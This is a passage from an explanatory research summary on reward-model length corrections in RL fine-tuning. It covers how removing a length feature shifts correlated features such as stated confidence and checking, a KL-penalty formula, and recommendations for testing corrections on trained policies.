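Outputs became shorter, as intended, but the policy's stated confidence also rose while it gave fewer correct answers. Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU didn't change, so testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed the problem. Training without the penalty left stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

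Their explanation is that removing one feature from a reward also affects whatever tends to accompany that feature in the policy's outputs. In a simplified case, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and each feature follows a normal distribution with a variance of one in the starting model's outputs. Removing a feature with a weight of 1 shifts the average of another feature $j$ by

$$\Delta_j=-\frac{\rho_j}{\beta}$$

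where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the two features in the starting model's outputs and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. If longer outputs contain more checks, removing a reward for length therefore also reduces checking. The correlation can differ between starting models, so two models can respond differently to the same correction.

Lamparth and colleagues use this case to prove that scores on a fixed set of outputs can't always show whether a correction has worked. They construct four starting models that are identical on every such score, yet the same correction works cleanly in one, works with a side effect in another, and harms the other two.

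One study tested two published length corrections on five learned reward models, using the models to pick the best of several answers. One correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of general prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models then favoured shorter ones. This matters for GRPO because it only compares outputs for the same problem. In one case, the accuracy of the chosen answers on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points.

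These experiments measured the confidence that the policy stated in words, and none used a reward computed from token probabilities. The theory covers any fixed numerical reward, which would include confidence from a frozen scorer. It does not cover a scorer that is updated during training, because the reward then changes.

The evidence for similar trade-offs with confidence rewards comes mostly from comparing single runs, sometimes on different models, so it establishes the cause less clearly than Lamparth and colleagues' repeated runs do.

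Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on outputs from the policy trained with it, using at least two different starting models, and measuring features that the correction didn't target. For a length penalty on a confidence reward, that would mean training policies with and without the penalty, then comparing their outputs for reasoning words, repetition, number of final answers and accuracy, as well as length.
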